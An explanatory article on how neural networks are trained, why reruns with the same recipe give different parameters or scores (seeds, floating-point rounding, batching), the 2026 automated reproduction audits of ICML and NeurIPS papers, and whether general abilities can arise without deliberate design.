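# Reproducibility of learned systems and whether stable general capabilities can arise without deliberate design

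## How a model is trained and what "stable" and "without design" can mean

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program gets its behaviour from data. A programmer writing a payroll system spells out each rule for tax and overtime, but a team building a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes no rules for grammar, arithmetic or translation. The team writes a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program predicts text well, and the program's abilities depend on those numbers. This raises the questions of whether running the same procedure again produces the same abilities, and whether such a procedure can produce broad, dependable ability that nobody specified. People who debate these questions often mean different things by "reproducible", "stable" and "design", and some of their disagreements stem from the mechanics of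 training.

### The training loop

Nearly all current learned systems are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers (for a language model, text in numerical form), multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the totals, and repeats this through many layers. The multipliers are the network's parameters. Open-1B, a small language model from the company Gensyn, has 1.61 billion of them. It is a convenient running example because Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published the whole recipe in *OPEN-1B*.

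Training starts with the computer setting the network's weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters, to random values. For Open-1B, it drew them from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. At this point the network's output is gibberish. The computer then repeats a loop that starts with taking a batch of data. For most of Open-1B's run, a batch was 1,152 stretches of text with 4,096 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the batch. A network that spread its probability evenly over Open-1B's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would have a loss of about 11.8, and one that always put full probability on the right token would have a loss of 0.

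Calculus then gives the gradient: for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved a little. The computer moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version of the method,

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss on the current batch, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (Open-1B uses a refinement that scales each parameter's step by a running average of its past gradients.) Then comes the next batch. Open-1B's run went round this loop 80,957 times, in 27.8 days of computing on 48 processors, and the loss on text kept out of training fell from 6.59 to 2.58. A loss of 2.58 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens; 6.59 corresponds to about 730.

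People chose the model's architecture (24 layers and the arithmetic in each), the loss, the data (two thirds general web pages, the rest educational pages, code and mathematics) and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. They also monitored training and fixed faults. When gradients crept upwards in an earlier attempt, the team traced the problem to code that was returning zeros, fixed it, and changed the architecture as a precaution.

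Nobody wrote the 1.61 billion final parameter values. The loss depends only on the output, so any arrangement of parameters that predicts well is acceptable, and the one the training loop reaches comes without an explanation. An engineer can print every parameter and still not know where the rule for English plurals is, or whether there is one. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah. People set the conditions for growth, and researchers then have to investigate the resulting mechanism, much as biologists do.

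### Why the same recipe gives different numbers

When a second team downloads the recipe and runs it, the starting parameters and the order of the data can differ, because the designers made them random on purpose. Many networks (though not Open-1B) also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The type of processor, the software version, and the compiler that turns code into machine instructions can differ too. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2022), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, count both the deliberate randomness and the hardware and software differences among 41 choices that can lead an experimenter to a false conclusion. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports different results from different versions of PyTorch, a widely used software library for training networks, and one task that was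 sensitive to the model of the computer's main processor.

The deliberate randomness is the easier kind to control. Computers produce "random" numbers with a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Open-1B's seed was 42, and it determined both the starting parameters and the order of the documents. Even so, running the same code with the same seed may not give the same model. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page of the library's manual, warns that identical results are not guaranteed across versions or platforms, and that an ordinary processor and a graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip on which most training runs) may give different results even with identical seeds. One reason is that each platform has its own random-number formula, so seed 42 gives different sequences on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU.

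The deeper reason is rounding. Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation: a fixed count of leading digits, and an exponent. In the common 32-bit format the leading part has room for 24 binary digits, roughly seven decimal ones, so large numbers sit on a coarse grid. Around 100,000,000 the grid points are 8 apart. Add 1 to 100,000,000 and the exact answer falls between two points, so the computer rounds it back down. Hence

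(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, and the number of possible results grows quickly as the sum gets longer. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different answers, all very close to the true sum of zero.

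A single training step contains an enormous number of sums, which a GPU computes by dividing the work among many small cores and combining the partial totals. GPU models differ in the number and size of these cores. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that software therefore divides the work differently on each model, which changes the order of the additions. The order can also change between runs on the same machine. In some operations, each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which cores finish first. PyTorch can also time several methods for the same calculation and keep the fastest, and small variations in the timing can lead it to choose a different method on the next run.

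Parallel chips can give exactly repeatable results. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. When a finished language model gives varying answers with its random choices switched off, the usual cause is batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the group changes how the chip splits its sums, so one user's answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in image generators. An exact replay gave an identical picture, but the same prompt and seed in a batch of eight gave a different one in nearly every case. Training is less repeatable because, when computing gradients, one of the fast routines that PyTorch offers for language models by default adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

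Differences in the last digit accumulate during training because each step begins from the parameters that the previous step produced. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, trained a small network 1,000 times to sort 2,708 scientific publications into seven classes. The inputs were identical in every run, and only the order of additions in one operation could vary. All 1,000 networks ended with different parameters but a similar loss. The "result" of training can therefore mean either a model's parameters or what the model does, and the parameters can differ a great deal while performance hardly changes.

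Training can be repeated exactly, but this slows the computation. Donaghy and colleagues made every sum run in the same order on every type of chip, so that an outsider can recompute any step of the run on ordinary hardware and compare the bits. Their software ran about five times slower than the optimised standard, which was one reason Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as much text as the comparable model OLMo 2 1B. The slowdown is smaller for running finished models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of speed at about 61 per cent in Thinking Machines Lab's first version and about 34 per cent after another team's improvements, and concludes that bit-exact repetition is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

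### What counts as getting the same result

Repeating a training run exactly can prove that a model came only from the data and recipe its makers declared. For most scientific purposes, though, exact repetition is too strict a requirement and provides too little information. Researchers more often want a reproduction, which means obtaining a published result again with the original code and data, or a replication, which means obtaining the same finding with new code, new data or a new training run. Definitions of these terms vary. The Association for Computing Machinery distinguishes them by whether the second team uses materials from the first, while the US National Academies distinguish them by whether the second team collects its own data. Gundersen and colleagues find both definitions ambiguous because neither specifies how close "consistent results" have to be.

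Their own example is a 1998 paper in which Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that a convolutional network, a type that scans an image with small filters, beat a plainer type at reading handwritten digits. Someone repeating the experiment today could require the new network to give every image the same label as the old one, but nobody can check this because the paper did not include the old network's labels. The 1998 claim only requires that the convolutional network make fewer errors than the plainer one again, and the support for it is stronger if the convolutional network also does better on another measure of success.

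Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, borrow the term "inferential reproducibility" from Goodman and colleagues (2016), who used it to mean drawing qualitatively similar conclusions from an independent replication or a fresh analysis. They apply the term to machine learning by asking whether one method still beats another when the hyperparameters and the kind of input change. They object that exact duplication supports conclusions only about "a single training configuration on a single test set".

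Their worked example is a method for summarising text that topped a public ranking. They retrained it alongside the older method it had displaced. Best run against best run, the newer method did win on news articles, by 44.41 points to 44.09 on one standard score, a statistically significant but small difference. That is a successful reproduction. Whether the newer method is better in general is a wider question, and for it their analysis takes in the whole range of hyperparameter settings and compares easy texts with hard ones. They also define a reliability coefficient,

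φ = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_Δ)

where σ²_s is the variation in scores between test sentences and σ²_Δ is the variation from everything else, such as the hyperparameters. When φ is close to 1, a score mostly reflects which sentence the model had to deal with. When φ is low, it mostly reflects how somebody happened to set up the training. One guideline they cite counts values below 0.5 as poor and above 0.9 as excellent.

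*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes a trade-off. The more of the original material a second team reuses, the more likely it is to get the same figures, but the less its success implies about any other setting. Bell (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, argues that useful, general findings require inferential reproducibility. That seems right for the question of whether a capability will appear again in the next model, which will have different data and a different size.

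### Stable in what respect

A capability is stable across reruns if retraining the model produces it again. If Gensyn had trained Open-1B a second time with seed 43, and the new model had answered school science questions about as well as the first, that ability would be stable in this sense, even if no parameter had the same value in both models.

Stability across inputs is how consistently a single trained model performs across the range of things people ask of it. For example, a model's arithmetic is unstable across inputs if it adds 48 and 27 correctly in digits but fails when the same sum is presented as a story about apples. If every training rerun produces a model with this weakness, the weakness is stable across reruns even though the arithmetic is unstable across inputs.

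Stability can also mean that what a model has learned lasts through further training or self-modification. Companies usually keep training a model after pretraining to fit it for particular uses, and the new adjustments can overwrite what the old ones achieved. The summarising method that Hagmann and colleagues examined is meant to prevent this by restraining the later adjustments. In self-modification, the system makes the changes itself, as when an AI agent rewrites its own code. The worry is whether an ability or a goal survives a long series of such changes.

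### Without whose design

"Without deliberate design" is a looser phrase still. Nobody designed Open-1B's parameters, but people designed almost everything around them.

In its mildest sense, "without design" means that a system people trained on purpose has a skill they didn't plan. For example, a team might train a model to continue web pages and later discover that it can decode a simple cipher. An ability to write code would be a poor example in Open-1B, because its makers set aside 12 per cent of the training data for code.

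A bolder claim is that general ability can come from a narrow training goal, such as predicting the next token. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that in 2019 and 2020 he and some colleagues at OpenAI noticed that relatively simple algorithms, given more computation and data, got better at "all kinds of cognitive tasks across the board", which had seemed very unlikely at the time. A developer who relies on this may very much want general ability but does not specify how the system should achieve it.

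"Without design" can also describe the method of search. In a blind search, variants arise at random and the ones that do better survive, with no plan of how a good one would work. Evolution, which produced the human brain, is the standard example. Gradient-based training is less blind, because the gradient gives a direction for every parameter at every step. A blind search can still serve a definite purpose. For example, an engineer who wants a robot to walk can generate thousands of random control programs, keep those that make it walk furthest, vary them and repeat, and will end up with a gait that nobody designed.

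In the strictest sense, an ability arises "without design" when nobody was trying to build it. Evolution also fits this sense, so an argument from evolution can easily slide from "no one knew how" to "no one was trying". An engineered example has to be hypothetical, such as an electricity company that trains a network to forecast demand and finds that it can plan, converse and write software. A text predictor that picks up chess is weak evidence that this can happen, because its makers wanted a capable model and its training text contained a great deal about chess.

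## The case that results from learned systems often cannot be reproduced

Few teams publish as much as the makers of Open-1B did. Most research on learned systems is published as a paper, sometimes with code. Sceptics argue that many of the findings could not be reproduced, and that researchers seldom find out which ones because checking is expensive and earns little credit. If they are right, published scores are poor evidence of what a given kind of training produces.

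### Early warnings

Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, made the best-known version of this complaint in December 2017. In a speech accepting an award for a paper that had proved its worth over ten years, he told the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS that the field had become alchemy. Alchemists made real discoveries, in metalworking and glass for instance, but could not tell which of their beliefs were sound. Rahimi thought people who trained neural networks were in a similar position, because they had tricks that worked but no tested explanation of why. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, objected that useful inventions have often come before the theory that explains them. That is a fair defence of working without a theory, but it does not address tricks that work in one laboratory and fail in another.

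*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), by Peter Henderson and colleagues, showed that changing only the random seed can produce significantly different results. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The team used one method to train a simulated animal to run ten times, with the same hyperparameters but a different seed each time. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard statistical test found a significant difference between the two average curves. Without labels, the curves would have seemed to come from two methods, one clearly better. Researchers at the time commonly compared methods on five runs or fewer, so some published improvements could have been due to chance.

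*Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, reports a more encouraging early result. One researcher tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers independently and succeeded with 162, or 64 per cent. He also recorded 26 features of each paper, including the number of authors and whether it looked intimidating, to see which were associated with success. The number of authors made no significant difference.

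### The audits of 2026

Few people have the patience to work through 255 papers. AI agents, in which a language model runs commands and edits files on its own, can now do much of this work. Several groups have used them on recent papers.

SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, ran the most demanding check. It tested all 168 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) picked for oral presentation in 2026, the top 0.7 per cent of 23,918 submissions. Its system read each paper, downloaded the available code, models and data, set up the software, ran the experiments and compared the results with each claim in the paper. According to a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI reproduced more than 40 per cent of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80 per cent in only 8. The median score was between 28 and 30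 per cent.

Press accounts disagree about the total from which those 34 and 8 papers come. 机器之心 gives 105 completed reruns. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives 92 papers, the ones with at least five checkable claims. The choice makes little difference, since 34 papers are 32 per cent of 105 or 37 per cent of 92, and 8 papers are 8 or 9 per cent. 程 describes the remaining 58 papers as impossible to reproduce, but 58 is 92 minus 34, so it can include papers for which SAI confirmed as many as two claims in five.

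Even on the more generous interpretation, the result supports the sceptics. SAI used the original materials wherever they existed, so its test was easier than a replication would have been. The papers were also the ones reviewers had liked best. But reviewers may favour ambitious work for oral presentation, and ambitious experiments can be harder to rerun, so the orals may not be the most reproducible papers at the conference.

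Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, covered far more of the same conference. For 19 days in July and August 2026, they invited anyone to have a coding agent try to reproduce an accepted paper and to publish a logbook of what it found. Abid counts 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. An automated judge graded the logbooks and found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers. It classed 266 papers, or 12 per cent, as fully reproduced, and found at least one falsified or contested claim in 23 per cent. The average paper had about 16 claims, so a single verified or contested claim is weak evidence about the paper as a whole.

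In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used AuditOwl, an auditing system built on a language model, to examine 100 experimental papers drawn at random from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each paper, an agent inspected the published code and tried to trace the results back to the lines that produced them. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of the papers, but it located the code behind every result it traced for only 8. It also reported 609 discrepancies between papers and code, with a median of 7 per paper, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity.

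The team had eleven machine-learning researchers check 120 of the discrepancies. They judged 1.7 per cent incorrect and 10 per cent either incorrect or trivial, which is a good record for an automated critic. However, their check covered only what AuditOwl flagged and did not measure how often the agent overlooked code that was there, so the 8 per cent figure depends on how thoroughly the agent searched. A paper can also fall outside the 8 per cent because the plotting script for one minor figure is missing, even if its main result is repeatable.

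### Missing code, retired models and papers that do not match

The simplest obstacle is missing code. 机器之心 reports that only 104 of the 168 ICML orals had public code, but does not explain how SAI completed 105 reruns. The article adds that a paper without code is in a sense safe from challenge, since nobody can show that its results cannot be reproduced.

*Position* (2026), a paper on making research easier to verify, tracks how often papers at five leading conferences shared code from 2021 to 2025. At the International Conference on Computer Vision, the share of papers with a link to code rose from 62 per cent in 2021 to 69 per cent in 2025. The share with training code rose from 40 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023, then fell to 35 per cent in 2025. The team used a language model to do the counting, after tuning its instructions to match a human's reading of 100 papers, and it tends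 to overcount slightly. Some of the recent fall may be due to delay, because authors sometimes add their code after a conference. Training code matters most for repeating a result, because an outsider needs it to check whether the same training method would produce such a model again. Test code and a finished set of parameters are enough only to confirm one particular model's score.

A paper may also link to code that is incomplete. *Release-code audit*, part of one entry in the Hugging Face challenge, describes a repository containing five files, which were a short introduction, a file named after a dataset, and three notebooks (documents that mix code with its output). The repository had no list of software versions, no raw logs, and nothing to connect each figure in the paper with the code that drew it. Human readers run into such obstacles too. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026)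 built their test of auditing agents from complaints that people had posted about 1,149 recent papers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

Four of the ICML orals depended on models that their providers had since taken offline, so nobody can run those experiments again. A model that stays online can also change under the same name. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 articles that used language models in experiments, all from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those seemed at first to come with complete materials, but 13 of the 18 proved unusable. The team ran the other five repeatedly and checked whether each published figure fell inside the range that covered 95 per cent of their estimates. They could not fully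 reproduce any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible.

Five studies are too few to estimate a rate. They also don't establish the cause, because a figure can change when the provider updates the model or when the model's answers vary even without an update. OpenAI offers "pinned" versions that it promises not to change in ways that affect the output, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how far this promise holds in practice. Outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's parameters, so even a perfect record of the experiment cannot show which cause was responsible.

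Cases in which the code runs but contradicts the paper are more troubling for the sceptics' opponents. One ICML oral promoted its method mainly for training only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters. SAI found that the version its authors released trained 6.31 per cent, about eight times as much. Another oral included a table of reliability scores awarded by a second model acting as judge, but the published code contained neither the judge nor any script that could compute the table. The Hugging Face challenge also produced confirmed cases. In one, the code trained the model on a different loss from the one the paper analysed mathematically. In another, filler tokens, which programmers add to make texts in a batch equally long, had distorted the evaluation. When the organisers contacted authors, some confirmed the findings and began corrections.

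*To Err Is Human* (2025) extends the search to the text of papers, and counts only objective errors such as wrong calculations, faulty formulas and contradictions. Its checker, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, flagged at least one error in 99.2 per cent of papers and an average of 4.7 per paper, according to 程. The 99.2 per cent is less alarming than it sounds, because a misprinted equation usually doesn't invalidate a paper and about one flag in six was a false alarm. A more useful figure is the 30.8 per cent of NeurIPS papers with at least one substantial error that could affect how a reader interprets the results. The checker also missed about four in ten real errors.

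Neither audit provides much evidence about dishonesty. A missing file or an outdated software library doesn't show that results were fabricated, and 程 stresses that a failed reproduction is very different from fraud. 机器之心's article took its title from an OpenAI researcher who dismissed papers at the leading conferences as full of exaggeration and fabrication, but the sceptical case does not depend on fraud. If an honest researcher edits a script after producing the last table and publishes the edited version, readers still cannot reproduce the results.

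### What a rerun costs

Even when a paper's code is complete and correct, the computing needed to rerun it can be expensive. SAI estimated what it would cost to rerun each of the 105 papers in full at Google Cloud's public prices. The median was about $8,900, but the estimate was above $100,000 for 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. A doctoral student who doubts a result might find $8,900, but hardly anyone will spend $100,000 to check another team's work, particularly since, as 机器之心 remarks, conferences seldom reopen a review when results fail to match, and by then the authors have usually been rewarded with citations or a job.

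Those estimates cover running each experiment as the paper describes it. Measuring how much the result varies with the seed requires repeating the training, and ten seeds take roughly ten times as much compute as one. The original authors would need that extra compute too, which helps explain why they so often publish a single run.

The more computing an experiment used, the fewer people can repeat it, so findings about the largest models get the least checking. A few teams have repeated the whole pretraining of small language models, including the Pythia family. To do the same for a leading commercial model, an outsider would have to spend a fortune on computing and would also need the data and training recipe, which the companies do not release. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the company's word or on evidence from smaller models to judge whether a second training run would produce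 the same abilities.

### When noise looks like progress

Missing files and high prices prevent reruns, so they provide little evidence about whether repeating the training would give the same result. More direct evidence comes from researchers who had everything they needed, changed only the random choices or the hardware, and got a different score.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Jesse Dodge and colleagues tested how much random seeds affect fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. They took BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it 2,100 times in total across four standard language tasks, changing only the seeds. One seed set the starting parameters of the small layer that fine-tuning adds to the model, another set the order of the training examples, and the two contributed about equally to the variation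 in scores. The best runs scored well above previously published results for the same model. A laboratory that tries a hundred seeds and publishes the best result can therefore appear to have a better method than one that tries a single seed. A reader who repeats the best run with a new seed will probably get a lower score, even if nobody made a mistake.

Reasoning models, which write out a long worked solution before answering, have made the problem worse, partly because researchers test them on very short exams. A favourite is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, which has 30 problems. Suppose that a model solves each of n problems with probability p, independently. Its score on one pass through the exam then has a standard deviation of

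σ = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, its score on a 30-problem exam has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so two equally good models will often score 10 points apart. With 500 problems, the standard deviation drops to about 2 points. Real exams mix easy and hard problems, which reduces the noise somewhat, but one more correct answer on a 30-problem exam still adds 3.3 points.

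Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the effect on actual models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Models normally pick their words partly at random, and the team changed the seed that controls this choice while keeping each model's parameters fixed. On the small exams, the standard deviation of the score across seeds was at least 5 points. Many papers had reported gains of a few points from further training by reinforcement learning. When the team retested the published models under uniform conditions, most of these gains were modest and far below the original claims, and many were within the variation between seeds. Gains from training on worked solutions held up better. The results undermine the reinforcement learning claims in particular, and they also show that careful testing can distinguish real improvement from chance.

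The obvious remedy is to set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable next token, so the same question should get the same answer every time. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by running four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on twelve combinations of hardware and settings: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at once, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. The models did their arithmetic in bfloat16, a widely used format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, compared with about seven in the 32-bit format.

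On the 30-problem exam, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the twelve combinations. That is about what the formula gives for a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem. Changing the number of GPUs had in effect the same result as changing a seed, although the experimenters had turned off every intentional source of randomness. The length of the model's answers also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens per problem. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was only 1.04 points. The two models that do not write long solutions varied by less than 2 points even on the 30-problem exam.

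Yuan and colleagues traced the differences to near-ties between tokens. At one point in a solution, the model on one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another configuration, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, so the model wrote a different word and continued from there. Near-ties are common in reasoning models, and a long solution contains thousands of chances for one to flip. In bfloat16, more than 90 per cent of the solutions to the 500 problems differed somewhere between configurations. In the 32-bit format, only 2.2 per cent did, and the variation in accuracy on the short exam disappeared.

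Computing everything in 32 bits doubles the memory and time that a model needs. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. Its results are almost as consistent as those of the full 32-bit version, and it uses 34 per cent less memory. Another option is to sample the model's words at random and average the results of many attempts. For the model whose results varied most, the spread between configurations fell from 1.7 points with 16 attempts per problem to 0.4 with 64. The experiments did not include models above 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is uncertain.

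Thinking Machines Lab addressed the variation that comes from batching. Its researchers sent a large open model the same request, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers all matched for the first 102 tokens, and then most gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" while a few gave "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the routines for three of the model's operations so that each sum runs in the same order regardless of batch size. After that, all 1,000 answers were identical. Fixing the order of the sums removes the variation completely on a given system, whereas more precise arithmetic makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely flip a token, even when the hardware changes.

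Researchers can measure all this noise, and they have good methods to reduce it or average it out. Some go further and argue that run-to-run variation is mostly harmless. Sceptics object to how results are reported in practice. When a paper gives one score from one run on 30 problems, with no measure of the noise, readers cannot tell whether a three-point gain is a real improvement or one lucky answer.

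### Whether the auditors are at fault

A failed rerun can also be the fault of whoever ran it. An agent may misread the instructions, install the wrong version of a library or give up too early, and the failure then counts against the paper. This is a serious objection to the 2026 audits.

SAI's median score of 28 to 30 per cent counts every unconfirmed claim as a failure, including claims that SAI never properly tested. When SAI leaves out experiments that did not run, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had, the median rises to between 42 and 50 per cent, and is 42 per cent for papers with at least three checkable claims. The lower figure therefore exaggerates the failure rate. The higher one may understate it, since one reason an experiment may not run is that its authors left out a file. Even on the higher figure, SAI could not confirm half or more of the claims it tested in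 a typical paper, and those are the failures that an opponent of the sceptics most needs to explain.

The Hugging Face challenge is more exposed to the objection because its participants had so little computing power. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of GPU time to each of the first 750 people who asked, and all the credits were gone by the third day. The whole allocation, $15,000, would not have paid for two reruns at SAI's median price. Participants could spend their own money, but many tested a reduced version of the experiment. Hugging Face's guide for the agents allowed this when the real set-up was unavailable or infeasible, as long as the agent labelled the result a "toy". It also let agents replace a paper's commercial model with a similar open one if the choice of model was not part of the paper's contribution. Where a paper had no published code, the agent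 had to write its own, which turns a reproduction into a replication and adds new sources of error.

Scaled-down tests can make a paper's claim look weaker or stronger than it is. One team tested a paper, hosted on Hugging Face, about working out where a photograph was taken, and concluded that an 18 per cent claim "does not reproduce at reduced scale". Some training methods only help with large models or large batches, so this result does not refute the original claim. Ighomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, supported another paper's claim on even weaker evidence. Ighomena gave a small commercial model ten mathematics problems, twice each, with none of the training that the paper was about. The model got 30 per cent right, and Ighomena called this "directionally consistent" with the paper's claim.

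Abid counts 242 papers on which independent teams reached conflicting results, or 11 per cent of all the papers examined. If only one team examined some of the papers, the true rate of disagreement must be higher, because those papers could not show a conflict. Some of the claimed falsifications also turned out to be wrong when other people reviewed them. A single agent's verdict is therefore weak evidence about a paper, and the 23 per cent of papers with a falsified or contested claim are best treated as papers that need further checking.

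There are also reasons not to blame the agents for every failed reproduction, since they now rerun scientific code well when the materials are in order. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues treat CORE-Bench Hard, a standard test of this skill, as saturated, meaning the best agents' scores have little room left to rise. They also warn that a high score can hide shortcuts and poor reliability. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes an experiment in which 936 agents spent twelve weeks writing and reviewing studies, and calls them reliable checkers when they actually run the code. Both findings suggest that when an agent has working code and enough hardware and still gets a different number, the problem may lie in the paper. An agent with a $20 budget and no code is in a much worse position to judge.

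Asking the authors could settle part of the disagreement, but neither SAI's percentages nor an automated judge's verdict requires this. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a procedure for doing so. Authors first fill in a checklist that connects each result to the code that computes it and states how much of the result the submitted materials can reproduce. An agent then checks the code, runs it where possible, and drafts a request for each problem it finds. A human reviewer must approve each request before it goes to the authors, who can respond with an explanation or correct the code or the paper. The agent then checks the revised version. In one example, the authors' script ran successfully but its output did not match the paper, so the reviewer approved a request to clarify or correct the result. The authors could then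 fix the code or the reported number before anyone recorded a final verdict.

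## The case that training gives stable results where it matters

Missing code and retired models can make a result impossible to reproduce, but they are not evidence that training itself is erratic. Researchers who control the whole process can repeat it and change only the random seed. They usually find that individual answers differ between runs, while average scores, the order in which skills appear and much of the internal structure are nearly the same. On this view, a training method gives dependable results even though each network it produces depends partly on chance.

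### Why equally good networks get different scores

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. The networks averaged 94.42 per cent accuracy on the 10,000 test photographs, and the best beat the worst by 1.4 points. In most years of competition on CIFAR-10, the two best methods were less than a point apart, so the choice of seed could have decided which ranked first.

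To find out whether the lucky networks were really better, Jordan split the test photographs in half. If some seeds produce better networks, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other. But the network with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

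Jordan's explanation starts with a single photograph. Suppose that a share p_i of all training runs produces a network that labels photograph i correctly. For one run picked at random, the result on that photograph is like the flip of a biased coin, which has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i). If the results on different photographs are independent, the variances add up, and the accuracy over n photographs has the variance

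Var(accuracy) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / n²

In a hypothetical test of 10,000 photographs, every run classifies the same 9,000 correctly and has an independent 50 per cent chance of being right on each of the other 1,000. The mean accuracy is 95 per cent. Each hard photograph adds 0.25 to the variance of the number correct and the easy ones add nothing, so the variance of the accuracy is 250 divided by 100,000,000, and the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. In a batch of thirty runs, the best and the worst would typically be more than half a point apart. This gap comes entirely from chance on the hard photographs, so no run is better than any other, and a new set of photographs would change the ranking.

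Jordan measured p_i for every real test photograph and put the values into the formula. It predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. Individual pairs of photographs also fit. In one pair, 36.2 per cent of the networks got the first photograph right and 60.7 per cent got the second right. If the two results were independent, 21.97 per cent should have got both right, and 21.83 per cent did. Jordan used the small amount of variance that the formula leaves over to estimate how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. The estimated standard deviation was about 0.03 points, and about the same for networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

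For a task with only two classes, researchers can estimate the noise between runs without training thousands of networks. Earlier researchers had noticed that when 30 to 40 per cent of networks label each photograph in a group a cat, 30 to 40 per cent of those photographs do show cats. So if a share q of runs votes "cat" on a photograph, the expected error rate on it is 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of the vote. The variance of the accuracy between runs is therefore about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test photographs. Jordan tested this formula on 511 two-class tasks, and it accounted for almost all the differences in noise between them.

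The argument depends heavily on independence. If results on different photographs tend to go together, the variance has an extra term for every pair:

Var(accuracy) = [Σ p_i(1 − p_i) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(i, j)] / n²

A thousand hard photographs make nearly a million such pairs, so even a tiny correlation matters. With a correlation of 0.01 between every two hard photographs, the standard deviation in the imaginary test would rise from 0.16 to 0.52 points. Now suppose the 1,000 hard items are instead long multiplication sums, and half of all runs learn to multiply. Each item still has a success rate of 50 per cent and the mean is still 95, but half the runs score 100 and the other half 90, and the runs that score 100 really are better. Each item's success rate is the same in both cases, so only the covariances can show whether the seed decides something important. Some language skills do seem to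 appear in only some seeds, which tests on photographs of cats and lorries were unlikely to reveal.

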